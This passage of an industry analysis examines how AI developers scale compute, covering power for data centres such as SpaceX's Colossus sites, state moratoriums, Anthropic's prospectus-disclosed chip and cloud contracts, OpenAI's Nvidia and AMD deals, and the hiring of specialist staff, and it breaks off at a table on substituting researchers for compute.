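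SpaceX saved time by reusing old buildings instead of putting up new shells. Colossus 1 occupies a former Electrolux factory, where the first 35 MW was working less than four months after construction began in April 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*. SpaceX is now also constructing new buildings. Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos (2026) predicted in *SpaceX 10GW in 2027* that MiniHard, a new building in Memphis, would reach 450–500 MW about five months after its frame started to go up.

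The company used temporary power to fill the gap. In mid-2025, when it was still called xAI, it bought a former power station just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where regulators let it run gas turbines for up to 12 months without a full permit, The Decoder reported. It rented many of the turbines from a specialist firm, Solaris. Ontiveros and colleagues counted 27 turbines there in February 2026 and 69 in July.

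The regional utility later gave Colossus 2 a permanent supply by connecting it to the grid around the start of December 2026, according to *Tennessee Valley Authority Connects SpaceX’s 1.2GW Colossus 2 Data Center* (Skidmore, 2026). Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said the connection would supply almost a gigawatt, but the utility did not confirm this. In November, Mississippi regulators had upheld a permit for 41 turbines with a combined capacity of 1.2 GW. SpaceX has agreed to remove 69 turbines over about a year.

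SpaceX gained more than 13 months by running Colossus 2 on turbines before it had a grid connection. On Epoch's figures, the site provided at least 640 megawatt-years of capacity before it was connected, as much as the finished Abilene campus could provide in nine months. But SpaceX took a large legal risk, since the lawsuit over its turbines could have idled tens of billions of dollars of equipment. It is unclear how often this approach can succeed. Knuhtsen, Ontiveros and Patel (2026), in *Elon Is Doing It Again*, report that SpaceX had 3.6 GW under construction in November and planned about 13 GW for 2027. They think this is possible, but it would require many more sites with gas, turbines and cooperative regulators.

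Other developers fill the gap with small sites. OpenAI and Anthropic were looking for data centres of 20–30 MW in September 2026 because their gigawatt projects were running late, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers* (Uko, 2026). A developer would need about 33 sites of 25 MW to match Abilene. Scattered sites would be better suited to answering customer requests, which each site can do on its own, than to a training run that needs all the chips to work closely together.

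Microsoft had the opposite problem in 2025, when its chips arrived before it had anywhere to run them. Tom's Hardware quotes Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as saying that he might have "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can’t plug in". One possible cause is that the company sharply cut back on leasing data centres in late 2024, as SemiAnalysis observed at the time. Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that by August 2026 Microsoft had signed contracts for more than 10 GW that year, but that the capacity will arrive only in late 2027 and 2028.

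### What faster power is worth

Newkirk and colleagues put a price on this kind of delay. They compared four ways to power a site with 100,000 H100 chips, which needs a supply of about 131 MW:

- A grid connection takes 2.5 to 5 years and usually provides the cheapest electricity.
- A private gas plant with diesel backup takes about 4 years, mainly because of the wait for turbines.
- Solar panels and batteries that distribute alternating current (AC), as the grid does, take 2 years.
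- Solar panels and batteries that distribute direct current (DC) also take 2 years. They cost 18% less on average than the AC version, since panels, batteries and chips all use DC and the site needs less conversion equipment.

The usual way to compare power sources is the levelised cost of energy, which is the lifetime cost divided by the lifetime output, with both discounted to the present. Newkirk and colleagues add the value of the computing that the site misses while it waits for power:

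adjusted cost = Σ [(B + O + V) ÷ (1 + r)^(t + 0.5)] ÷ Σ [E ÷ (1 + r)^(t + 0.5)]

V = number of chips × idle hours in the year × value of a chip-hour

In each year t, B is the cost of building the power system, O is the cost of running it, V is the lost computing, and E is the energy delivered. The discount rate r is 7%, and the sums run to year 27 for every design. They value a chip-hour at $2.40, the market rent for an H100, reasoning that a company that can't earn that much from its own chips should rent them out.

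At that price, a year's delay costs $2.1 billion. Suppose grid power costs 6 cents per kilowatt-hour and DC solar costs 27 cents, the estimate for West Texas. A site that draws 100 MW on average would save about $184 million a year by using the grid, and 25 years of those savings are also worth about $2.1 billion today. Waiting for the grid is therefore worthwhile only if a connection takes at most about a year longer than solar. This matches the detailed results for East Texas and Georgia, where the grid is the better choice because power costs less than 6 cents and a connection takes three years.

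Nationwide, DC solar had the lowest adjusted cost in 85% of locations and the grid in the other 15%. If gas plants took three years, DC solar would have the lowest adjusted cost in 55% of locations, gas in 35% and the grid in 9%.

These shares depend heavily on the rent of $2.40 per chip-hour. Newkirk and colleagues calculate that DC solar and the grid break even at $1.61 per chip-hour in the median location. They also count the full rent as lost, which is right only for a company that already has the chips, like Microsoft in 2025. For a builder that hasn't ordered them yet, the cost of the chips has to be subtracted from the rent. At Epoch's $26 billion per gigawatt, spread over an assumed four-year life, each chip costs about $0.79 an hour. That leaves $1.61, so DC solar would beat the grid for such a builder in only about half of locations.

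Recent rents are a second test. An H100 and its share of the server need about 1.06 kW at peak, so a rent of $2.40 an hour equals about $20 million per megawatt a year. The table converts other rents in the same way. IREN's own figures come from its investor call, and the two lowest come from Ontiveros and colleagues.

| Rent | $m per MW per year | $ per H100-hour | After chip costs |
|---|---|---|---|
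| SemiAnalysis's cautious assumption for new chips | 12 | 1.46 | 0.67 |
| Microsoft's capacity for OpenAI | 14 | 1.70 | 0.91 |
| Newkirk and colleagues' assumption | 20 | 2.40 | 1.61 |
| IREN, new five-year contract | 22 | 2.67 | 1.88 |
| IREN, new shorter contract | over 40 | over 4.85 | over 4.06 |

The $2.40 assumption is reasonable for new long contracts and low for short ones. At IREN's latest prices, fast power is worth paying for in most places, even after chip costs. At the two lowest rents, a builder that can delay its chip order should wait for the grid in more than half of places. The choice depends on rents in the years that would be lost to a delay, so a builder choosing its power source today has to guess rents two to five years ahead.

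The analysis is weaker on lead times for gas. Even in its optimistic case a gas plant takes three years, yet Crusoe installed 360 MW of small turbines in 13 months, and SpaceX had turbines running within eight months of clearing land. Newkirk and colleagues mention rented turbines but expect builders to use up the supply. While that supply lasts, gas is probably the better option in more places than they estimate. SemiAnalysis counts 75 GW of firm orders for on-site generation at AI data centres, which shows that builders are paying for speed.

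The DC design also has practical problems. Some of its safety equipment is not yet on the market, few electricians have experience with it, and solar at this scale needs hundreds or thousands of acres.

### Political pauses and construction starts

States can also stop a builder from starting its next stage. Long and Webb (2026) report in *‘I wouldn't call it panic’* that New York imposed a one-year moratorium on new data centres in July 2026. In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott paused new grid approvals and state permits in August and widened the pause in September.

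The elections of November 2026 brought in more governors who favour limits. Thomas (2026), in *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America’s Planned Data Centers*, calculates that the nine states with a promised or existing pause hold 158.6 GW of planned capacity. More than half, 88.4 GW, is in Texas, where Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa has suggested a moratorium until the state passes new laws. Ohio has 21.9 GW that is not yet under construction, and its governor-elect wants a halt until data centres use union labour, pay all their utility costs and bring their own energy. Georgia has 20.2 GW, and its governor-elect wants to pause all new construction. Data Center Watch (2026), in *Support for Data Center Regulation Gains Ground in 2026 Midterm Elections*, found that 35% of 34 newly elected governors supported bans or moratoriums and another 59% supported regulation or conditions.

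Pledges to pause data centre projects may lead to weaker rules, because most candidates promised a pause only until new rules are ready, and Republicans still control the Texas Senate and both chambers in Ohio. Data centres already under construction are less exposed because the pledges mainly concern new projects.

This gives developers a reason to break ground early. In the earlier example of a second 1 GW block, if delay costs $10 billion, waiting a year is worth $12 billion and committing now is worth $6 billion. If there is an even chance that a pause will permanently stop the second block, the value of waiting falls to $6 billion, the same as committing now. A temporary pause is less serious because it only adds to the delay. Developers can't rely on on-site gas to get around these limits, because the governor often controls the office that issues the air permit.

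Construction starts fell before the elections and then recovered. Cleanview, which counts a start when foundations and steel go in, reported a record 11.7 GW across 96 buildings in the second quarter of 2026 and 8.4 GW across 65 buildings in the third. Starts in October totalled 4.6 GW, the second-highest monthly figure on record, and at that pace the fourth quarter would reach about 14 GW.

Three large buildings, including Microsoft's at Abilene, made up 35% of the October figure. If they had started a month earlier, the third-quarter fall would have been 14% instead of 28%. Their timing would explain only part of the slowdown, though, because the number of buildings fell by about a third. Texas had paused approvals during that quarter, and some developers may have hurried to start in October before the vote, but the count alone can't establish either cause. Any effect of the new governors'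 pledges should appear in the monthly starts from 2027, once state legislatures meet.

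## Chips and compute contracts

How freely a developer can change its build-up plans depends on its contracts with chip and cloud suppliers. Most of these contracts are private, but a company that wants to list its shares in the US has to disclose its largest commitments. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the share prospectus it filed on 26 October and amended on 2 and 10 November, is therefore an unusually full record of these commitments.

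The table lists the contracts that the prospectus names. The terms come from Tom's Hardware, except for the Google minimum. Anthropic raised that minimum in the 2 November amendment, according to Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026).

| Supplier | Chips | Amount ($bn) | Term | Anthropic's right to leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | TPUs | At least 121.3 | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract and doesn't put it right |
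| Amazon | Trainium and others | At least 110 | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract and doesn't put it right |
| Broadcom | TPUs | About 161.2 in rent, before interest | Five-year leases, from 2026 | Only on default |
| Microsoft | Nvidia | At least 44.9 | November 2026 to May 2033 | Serious breach, or for tranches that Microsoft doesn't deliver |
| SpaceXAI | Nvidia | Up to 120.5 | Into 2029 | 90 days' notice, after initial periods that end in January and March 2027 |
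| Nscale | Nvidia Vera Rubin | Up to 44.6 | Into 2033 | Serious breach, or missed delivery or availability targets |
| Lambda | Nvidia | About 41.3 | Into 2034 | Serious breach or missed delivery; either side can end $34.9bn of it if Lambda doesn't secure a building in time |
| AMD | Instinct MI450 | Probably over 20, no fixed sum | First capacity in 2027 | Only if AMD seriously breaches the contract and doesn't put it right |
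| Google and other TPU providers | TPUs | About 125–150, no fixed sum | Deliveries from 2028 to 2031 | Not disclosed |

Anthropic's contracts with Google, Amazon and Broadcom total about $392 billion, and it can't end any of them just because it has fewer customers than it expected.

### Who bears the loss

Each kind of contract term puts the risk on a different company:

| Term | If customers don't appear | If power or chips don't appear |
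|---|---|---|
| Minimum payment | The buyer pays for capacity it doesn't use | The supplier usually goes unpaid, and the buyer has no capacity |
| Delivery tranches | The buyer still owes for the tranches it has ordered | The supplier carries the cost of the late tranche |
| Funding milestones | The investor keeps the remaining money, and the developer must find it elsewhere | The same |
| Cancellation right | The supplier has to find another customer | The buyer can leave, but has to find capacity elsewhere |
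| Prepayment | The buyer has already paid | The buyer needs a refund from a supplier that may be short of cash |
| Guarantee | The guarantor repays lenders up to a limit | It depends on whether the guarantee starts before the equipment works |
| Shares that vest with capacity | The buyer gets fewer shares, and the supplier sells fewer chips | The same |

Anthropic's contract with Google sets a minimum payment. In a September draft of its prospectus, quoted by CNA, Anthropic wrote: "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference." Spread evenly over the term, the minimum is about $16.5 billion a year. If Anthropic used only $10 billion of capacity in one of those years, it would owe about $6.5 billion more for capacity it did not use. In return, Google can build data centres knowing that someone will pay for them.

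Microsoft bears more of the risk of late construction because Anthropic can drop any tranche that doesn't arrive. Such a clause saves Anthropic from paying for a site that doesn't exist, though Anthropic still loses the time it spent waiting. The clause could matter because much of Microsoft's leased capacity will arrive late, and 85% of the Lambda contract depends on a building that Lambda may not get.

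SpaceXAI's contract has almost the same headline value as Google's, but it commits Anthropic to far less. The original agreement, from May 2026, cost $1.25 billion a month. The Information reported that neither side could give notice for the first three months, so the deal would last at least six. Later agreements added capacity and will raise the monthly bill to about $3.1 billion once all of it is delivered, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. If Anthropic gave notice on all the agreements at the end of March 2027, it would owe at most about $22 billion for the seven months from December, less than a fifth of the $120.5 billion headline value.

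But SpaceXAI, which competes with Anthropic, can also end the contract. Anthropic would then have 90 days to replace capacity that it normally buys more than a year ahead.

A supplier can let a customer out of a contract more cheaply when it can easily rent the chips to someone else. Andrew Giudici of the ratings agency KBRA says TPUs are riskier to re-lease than Nvidia chips because fewer customers can use them, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* (2026). This may be why Anthropic's easiest exits are from contracts for Nvidia chips, while its TPU contracts are among the hardest to leave.

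### Suppliers that lend to their customers

Several of Anthropic's suppliers also finance it, and they release the money in stages. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes a March 2026 agreement that lets Anthropic pay its quarterly chip rent with up to $42 billion of notes, which are promises to pay Broadcom later. Anthropic receives no cash from the notes, and the interest is added to the debt.

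The notes normally carry interest of 9% a year. The rate rises to 13% if Anthropic misses revenue conditions in the agreement, and Broadcom may then be able to convert the notes into shares at 85% of the market price. If Anthropic covered $1 billion of rent with notes and paid nothing for three years, it would owe about $1.31 billion at the lower rate and $1.47 billion at the higher one. Converting at 85% would give Broadcom shares worth about 18% more than the debt. The notes protect Anthropic from a temporary cash shortage, but they become much more expensive if it misses the revenue conditions.

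Google and Amazon also attach conditions to their investments. Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, and that part of Amazon's funding depends on how much capacity is in place. Anthropic blacked out the exact targets. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026), Amazon has invested about $18 billion and committed up to $15 billion more, subject to conditions. If revenue falls short, Anthropic could lose access to the conditional funding just as it struggles to make its minimum payments.

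Broadcom has also added to the loan guarantees described earlier. In October 2026, a group that included Bank of America and Blackstone agreed to finance a new company's $63 billion purchase of chips and networking equipment, which the company will lease to Anthropic from 2027. If Anthropic stops paying, the equipment will be sold. If the sale raises less than 72.5% of the outstanding amount, Broadcom will pay the difference.

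Suppose $40 billion is outstanding when Anthropic defaults, and Broadcom has guaranteed that the lenders will recover $29 billion. If the equipment sells for $20 billion, Broadcom pays $9 billion and the lenders lose $11 billion. If it sells for $32 billion, Broadcom pays nothing and the lenders lose $8 billion. The lenders therefore bear the first $11 billion of any loss, and Broadcom bears the risk of a larger one if old TPUs turn out to be nearly worthless.

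UA.News puts Broadcom's maximum liability at about $43 billion once the equipment is running. In a default, Broadcom would probably lose one of its largest customers and have to pay on the guarantee, and it might not recover the notes. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh of Columbia Business School says supplier guarantees may make each loan safer while concentrating the financial system's overall risk.

### OpenAI's deals with Nvidia and AMD

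OpenAI made even larger announcements in 2025. Observer's *Anthropic Strikes Major Compute Deal With Google, Echoing OpenAI’s Chip Alliances* (2025) lists deals for 10 GW with Nvidia and 6 GW with AMD, and a five-year, $300 billion partnership with Oracle. The Nvidia and AMD deals linked money or shares to working capacity, but in different ways.

Nvidia signed a non-binding letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in instalments as each gigawatt of data-centre capacity came into use. The $10 billion per gigawatt would have covered between two-fifths and half of the cost of servers and networks by Epoch AI's estimates, depending on whether the deal counted IT power or facility power. OpenAI would have had to find the rest elsewhere. If demand had collapsed after 2 GW, Nvidia would have kept the other $80 billion.

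Nvidia and OpenAI had still not turned their letter of intent into a binding contract in early 2026, when Nvidia instead put $30 billion into an OpenAI funding round. A letter of intent leaves both sides free to reconsider, so it is much weaker evidence of future capacity than a contractual minimum payment.

AMD gave OpenAI a financial reason to keep buying its chips. OpenAI received warrants (rights to buy shares at a fixed price) for up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each. The first batch vests with the first gigawatt of chips, which the companies planned for the second half of 2026, and later batches vest as purchases approach 6 gigawatts. Vesting also requires AMD's share price to reach certain targets, the highest of which is $600. At that price, all 160 million shares would be worth about $96 billion.

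These warrants act as a discount that AMD's shareholders fund by owning a smaller share of the company. If OpenAI doesn't deploy the chips, AMD loses the sales but doesn't have to issue the shares. In its deal with Anthropic, AMD has instead agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's stock, according to CNA.

### Older chips now or newer chips later

A contract also determines which generation of chips a developer gets. Nscale, for example, has to supply Anthropic with Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems. An equipment lease ties the developer to particular machines for years, whereas a minimum payment to a cloud company may allow it to switch to newer ones.

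Suppose a developer has an empty 100 MW hall and can fill it now or wait a year. At the trend described earlier, chips bought a year later would do about 1.44 times as much work. If the developer buys now, its chips do one unit of work each year. The total work done t years from now is:

buy now: t

buy in a year: 1.44 × (t − 1)

The later purchase catches up in total work after about 3.3 years. After five years, it has done 5.7 units of work, compared with 5.0 for the earlier purchase. But waiting leaves the developer without capacity for a year, while a hall that cost about $1.2 billion stands empty.

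A developer that waits a year for faster chips may not earn more from them. If the newer chips push down the price of compute in proportion to their extra speed, the developer earns the same each month as it would have earned from the older chips a year earlier, so waiting just delays its income. Waiting is worthwhile only if prices fall more slowly than chips improve, or if the developer needs the newer chips to train a model that the older ones could not handle.

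Early buyers can also rent out old chips while compute is scarce. Anthropic rents chips at SpaceXAI's Colossus 1, including H100s. If the shortage ends, Anthropic could give 90 days' notice and leave SpaceXAI with those chips. Under a five-year lease, Anthropic would have to keep paying for the chips even after they became uncompetitive.

Buildings last much longer than chips. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, cites a TeraWulf filing that describes a twenty-year lease of about 401 MW in Kentucky, with delivery in stages during 2027 and 2028. A tenant on five-year chip leases would have to equip such a site four times, and would be betting that later generations of chips will suit its power and cooling.

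### Buying ahead and filling the gap

Anthropic's revenue grew 14-fold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, so the company could hardly have forecast its needs accurately when it bought capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. When demand exceeds its contracted capacity, it rents short-term compute, which "typically carries a higher cost per unit", according to its prospectus.

A simple rule shows how much firm capacity to order. One more unit of firm capacity costs c, whether or not the developer uses it. Without it, the developer pays s for short-term capacity, but only if demand turns out to be high enough. It should therefore keep ordering until:

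probability that demand exceeds firm capacity = c ÷ s

At the rents IREN reported, a megawatt costs about $22 million a year on a five-year contract and over $40 million on a shorter one. The long-term price is at most 55% of the short-term price, so a developer should accept up to a 55% chance of running short of long-term capacity at these prices. Occasionally paying high short-term prices is therefore not necessarily a sign of bad planning.

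The rule assumes that short-term capacity is always available. If it has sold out, s becomes the developer's lost revenue. With the earlier estimates for the Louisiana site ($1.3 billion a month in lost revenue and $200 million in chip leases), the ratio falls to about 0.15, so the developer should order enough capacity to keep the chance of running short to about 15%. Developers therefore have a strong reason to sign large firm contracts during a shortage, even if they expect to leave some of the capacity idle.

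Anthropic bought $5 billion of short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026, Infobae reports. It made an operating loss of $567 million that quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the previous one. If the full $5 billion counted as an expense in the third quarter, it made up about half of the company's compute bill, and paying about 11% less for it would have avoided the loss.

### What the published totals count

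Estimates of Anthropic's commitments range from about $518 billion to more than $900 billion. Some of the difference comes from new contracts, but the totals also count different things:

| Total ($bn) | Date | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 518 | September draft | Six suppliers: firm amounts for Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Broadcom, the maximum for SpaceXAI and an estimate for AMD |
| 542–567 | October filing | $417bn of minimum payments under contracts from 2026, plus $125–150bn of TPUs for 2028–31 |
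| 782–807 | October filing | Every contract in the supplier table, with minimums, maximums and estimates added together |
| 895.4 | 2 November amendment | Anthropic's own total for purchase commitments and leases |
| 900.9 | 10 November amendment | The same, updated |

*Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports the second of these totals and says that Anthropic signed the $417 billion of deals on 31 December 2025. The date is probably a misreading. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) reports that Anthropic had only $54.6 billion of non-cancellable compute commitments at the end of 2025, and the German article *Anthropic-Aktie kommt* (2026) describes the $417 billion as minimum payments under contracts that Anthropic signed or extended after the start of 2026.

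Tom's Hardware calculated the $782–807 billion range because Anthropic had left its own total blank in October. The range is useful for comparing suppliers, but it doesn't measure what Anthropic must pay, because it includes the full SpaceXAI amount, which Anthropic can largely avoid, and up to $150 billion of future TPUs with no fixed price.

The $900.9 billion figure in Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) is the best single total, because Anthropic calculated it from all its contracts. It leaves out $150–175 billion of possible payments without fixed amounts, which Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) lists separately. Contracts with stated amounts and named suppliers account for at most about $644 billion. The remaining $257 billion or more probably includes long building leases and some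 of the $125.2 billion in rent that Forlini reports for Anthropic Direct.

Anthropic's own total in the 2 November amendment is $895.4 billion, but $213.8 billion of that is subject to termination rights or to conditions such as financing, buildings and permits. This leaves about $682 billion that Anthropic has to pay if its suppliers deliver. Of the full $895.4 billion, only $69.8 billion falls due in the year to September 2027, and about half falls due after 2030.

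### Has flexible spending become debt?

Critics argue that these contracts have removed the main advantage of renting compute. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic’s Updated S-1* (2026), for example, says that cloud computing has changed from a flexible expense into debt that companies can't cancel.

It is fair to compare Anthropic's firm minimum payments to debt, because Anthropic owes fixed sums whether or not it has customers. But a borrower has already received its money, whereas Anthropic pays for most of its compute as suppliers deliver it, and may owe nothing if a supplier fails to deliver. The comparison also doesn't fit contracts like SpaceXAI's, where most of the spending remains optional.

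Anthropic's customers have made much weaker commitments to it than it has made to its suppliers. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic is on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from business customers who pay by usage, and that many customers can cut back or leave at short notice. At the end of June, customers had contracted for about $10.8 billion of future services, while Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments, excluding equipment leases, were $265.6 billion, about 25 times as much. The company is now offering discounts to customers who accept multi-year minimums.

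Anthropic's best reply is that its compute has paid for itself so far. Its revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in the first quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic says this happened because it had bought the capacity in advance, so the cost did not rise with demand. It also held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, nearly twice what falls due in the following year.

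Anthropic has since raised more. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that the November share sale raised $81.3 billion, some of which went to existing shareholders. A separate sale to AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and the chip manufacturer TSMC raised $26 billion. Suppliers and their manufacturers have therefore provided the equivalent of more than a third of Anthropic's commitments for the next year.

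The revenue ratio is less reassuring about later years, because fixed costs can also hurt Anthropic. In the third quarter of 2026, its revenue grew by 47% while its compute costs grew by about 76%. Revenue per dollar of compute fell to $1.72, and each extra dollar spent on compute came with only about $1.25 of extra revenue. Expensive short-term capacity explains some of this decline. New capacity also often arrives before the customers who will use it.

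Larger payments begin in late 2027. Infobae reports that $447.5 billion of the commitments falls due by the end of 2030, which works out at an average of $116 billion a year after September 2027. If compute stayed at 58% of revenue, as in the third quarter, Anthropic would need about $200 billion a year in revenue to support those payments. That is close to the company's projection for 2028, but three times its annualised third-quarter revenue. If revenue stayed at the third-quarter level, the payments would equal about 170% of it.

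## Hiring and training specialist staff

A builder has to recruit specialist staff close to the time it needs them and then keep them, because most employees can leave within weeks. It can secure chips years ahead, since compute contracts can bind both sides for a decade. How early it must start recruiting depends on the work the staff will do.

| Group | Time to train or recruit | Sign of a shortage | When the build-up needs them |
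|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Typically five or six years for a US doctorate; weeks or months to hire from a rival | A reported $250 million offer from Meta to one researcher | Before the chips arrive, to plan experiments |
| Chip and cluster engineers | Often years of work on earlier clusters | Some OpenAI posts open for about two years | From the design of the halls to the final tests, then for repairs |
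| Data-centre operators | Probably months for an experienced technician | Little public evidence | Shortly before the first hall has power |
| Construction trades | Usually four or five years for a US electrician's apprenticeship | 58 GW of US data centres under construction at once | From groundworks to fit-out |

An electrician's apprenticeship takes longer than building even the largest AI campuses. A builder can't train electricians in time for a site it has already started, so it has to hire them away from other projects. States can plan further ahead by running national talent programmes or recruiting citizens who trained abroad, as Taiwan did for its chip industry.

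The developer Giga Energy broke ground in July 2026 on a 60 MW data centre in Hunt County, Texas, which it plans to open in spring 2027. It expects about 300 construction jobs and 24 permanent ones, according to BIC Magazine. That is 5 construction workers and 0.4 permanent staff per megawatt. At those rates, the 58 GW under construction in the US would need about 290,000 construction workers and 23,000 permanent staff. These totals could be far off, because they scale up one developer's forecast and large sites may need fewer people per megawatt. Giga also makes much of the building in a factory, which moves some of the work off site.

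Operators are cheap to hire early. The 24 permanent jobs in Texas pay $116,000–180,000 a year, so six months of salaries would cost about $1.8 million. At the rents IREN charges on five-year contracts, the site could earn roughly $85–110 million a month, depending on whether the 60 MW includes cooling. A one-day delay for lack of operators would therefore cost more than hiring all 24 six months early.

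Chip and cluster engineers are harder to find, because they learn much of their work on large clusters, which few companies have. In August 2026, *OpenAI hiring trends*, a page on the job-alert site FirstIn, showed that OpenAI had advertised for 2.3 years for an engineer in collective communication, the software that lets chips exchange results. It had advertised a job in power management for 1.8 years. This is weak evidence of a shortage, since a company may leave an advert up to hire several people. Denain and Hutcheson (2026) point out in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* that one advert may lead to ten hires or none.

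A company that contracts out engineering work needs fewer engineers of its own. In March 2026, Denain and Hutcheson found 21 openings in OpenAI's chip project and no chip openings at Anthropic, which was not designing its own chips. Anthropic was looking for people to direct outside data-centre designers, and had three openings for lawyers to negotiate data-centre contracts. Sales and related work made up 31% of all openings at Anthropic and 28% at OpenAI, while research made up 12% and 7%. A company's headcount can therefore grow quickly without a similar increase in researchers.

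### Headcount and compute per employee

Published headcounts differ widely. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* (Heninger and Kidd, 2025) puts OpenAI's staff at about 7,400, using figures from market research firms, but media reports gave about half as many. A Financial Times report of 4,500 employees in March 2026, cited in The Indian Express' *OpenAI to nearly double workforce to 8,000 by end-2026*, supports the lower figures, though Reuters could not verify it.

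The table below combines the lower counts with compute estimates from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). OpenAI had 770 employees in November 2023. The later headcounts assume steady growth from then until March 2026.

| End of year | OpenAI's power (GW) | Compute (thousand H100-equivalents) | Employees | H100-equivalents per employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 | 103 | 770 | 130 |
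| 2024 | 0.6 | 386 | about 1,800 | 210 |
| 2025 | 1.9 | 1,743 | about 3,800 | 460 |

OpenAI's compute grew about 17-fold in two years and its staff about fivefold, so compute per employee rose about 3.5-fold. About half of the compute in 2025 served customers, leaving about 230 H100-equivalents per employee for research and training.

The same calculation for five developers at the end of 2025 gives:

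| Developer | Employees | Compute (thousand H100-equivalents) | H100-equivalents per employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | about 3,800 | 1,743 | 460 |
| Anthropic | about 2,900 | 1,190 | 410 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | about 3,000 | 996 | 330 |
| SpaceXAI | probably under 2,300 | 615 | probably over 260 |
| Google DeepMind | about 7,300 | 1,583 | 220 |

The Anthropic headcount is estimated by assuming steady growth from 2,300 in September 2025 (Heninger and Kidd) to 5,300 a year later (Anthropic's prospectus). Heninger and Kidd found too little data to estimate a trend for SpaceXAI, but its latest headcount was below Anthropic's.

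Google DeepMind's position is uncertain because Epoch AI's range for its compute implies about 140 to 350 H100-equivalents per employee. Epoch's *AI companies* also warns that many OpenAI employees do support work that other parts of Google do for DeepMind. Excluding those employees would widen the gap between the two companies.

Compute has continued to grow faster than staff in 2026. Anthropic's headcount rose about 2.3-fold in the year to September, while its compute spending has been growing fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, or about $7.5 million per employee at an annual rate. OpenAI planned to roughly double its staff over the year, to 8,000, and to roughly triple its compute spending.

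### Staff first, compute first, or both together

Some new companies have hired researchers long before they had much compute. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024, and it had about 50 employees a year later. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025, and it had raised $2 billion by July. At Epoch's rates, that would buy servers and networks for at most 77 MW, less than a tenth of the Abilene campus. The company had about 100 employees in 2026 and has released a model called Inkling.

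A company that starts by hiring a small team can test its methods cheaply on rented chips before committing to a large cluster. But a rival with more money and compute may hire the team's members away. In 2025, for example, Meta recruited Daniel Gross, one of Safe Superintelligence's three founders.

Meta already owned a very large number of chips when it set up Meta Superintelligence Labs on 30 June 2025, but it did not yet have the staff it wanted. To lead the lab, it hired Alexandr Wang, the head of Scale AI, which labels training data, and paid a reported $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale. Buying a stake let Meta recruit Wang and some of his colleagues without taking over the whole company, which still had about 1,200 employees in 2025.

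Meta also offered very high pay to individuals. Matt Deitke, a researcher in his mid-twenties, reportedly turned down $125 million before accepting $250 million. At Epoch's rates, $250 million would buy about 9.6 MW of servers and networks, or roughly 12,000 H100-equivalents. That is about 1.2% of the compute that Meta Superintelligence Labs had at the end of 2025. If Deitke made the group's compute more than 1.2% more productive, he would be worth more to Meta than the extra chips, although Meta could not know beforehand how much difference he would make. This helps explain why pay has risen with cluster size.

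The group released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026, a little over nine months after Meta set up the group. Recruiting staff and training a model therefore took less time than building most large data centres. But Meta already had experienced AI researchers, so a newcomer with the same chips would probably have taken longer.

High pay did not stop people from leaving Meta. Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist, left and in December 2025 co-founded Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, which then raised $1.03 billion. OpenAI hired a prominent researcher who had led work at Meta Superintelligence Labs, according to Haranas (2026) in *OpenAI 5 Huge Hires From Google, Meta, OpenClaw And ServiceNow In 2026*. The effect of these departures on Meta's models is hard to judge from outside.

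SpaceXAI also built compute faster than it could use it. It's unclear whether the company lacked researchers, customers or both. It recovers some of the cost by renting chips to Anthropic and Google. A builder that has researchers but no chips has no similar way to recover what it pays them.

OpenAI and Anthropic have expanded staff and compute together. This lets engineers learn on each cluster before they run a larger one, and researchers don't have to wait years for chips. It carries the usual risk of a parallel build-up, but salaries are usually the smaller part of the money at stake. Epoch AI estimated from press reports that Anthropic's expenses in 2025 were about $9.7 billion, of which about $6.8 billion went on compute. Even if the rest had all gone on staff, compute would have cost more than twice as much.

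### Can researchers replace compute?

Acquiring either compute or staff first is less wasteful if one can partly replace the other. Researchers might save compute by designing better experiments, and a company with plenty of compute might try more ideas instead.

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company that minimises its costs will use σ% more compute per employee. The two inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. If σ is zero, the company needs them in fixed proportions, as in the bottleneck rule. A common formula for research effort is:

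research effort = [γ × K^ρ + (1 − γ) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

K is research compute, L is staff, and γ is the weight on compute. If both inputs start at 1 and have equal weight, increasing only one of them multiplies research effort as follows:

| σ | One input doubles | One input grows tenfold |
|---|---|---|
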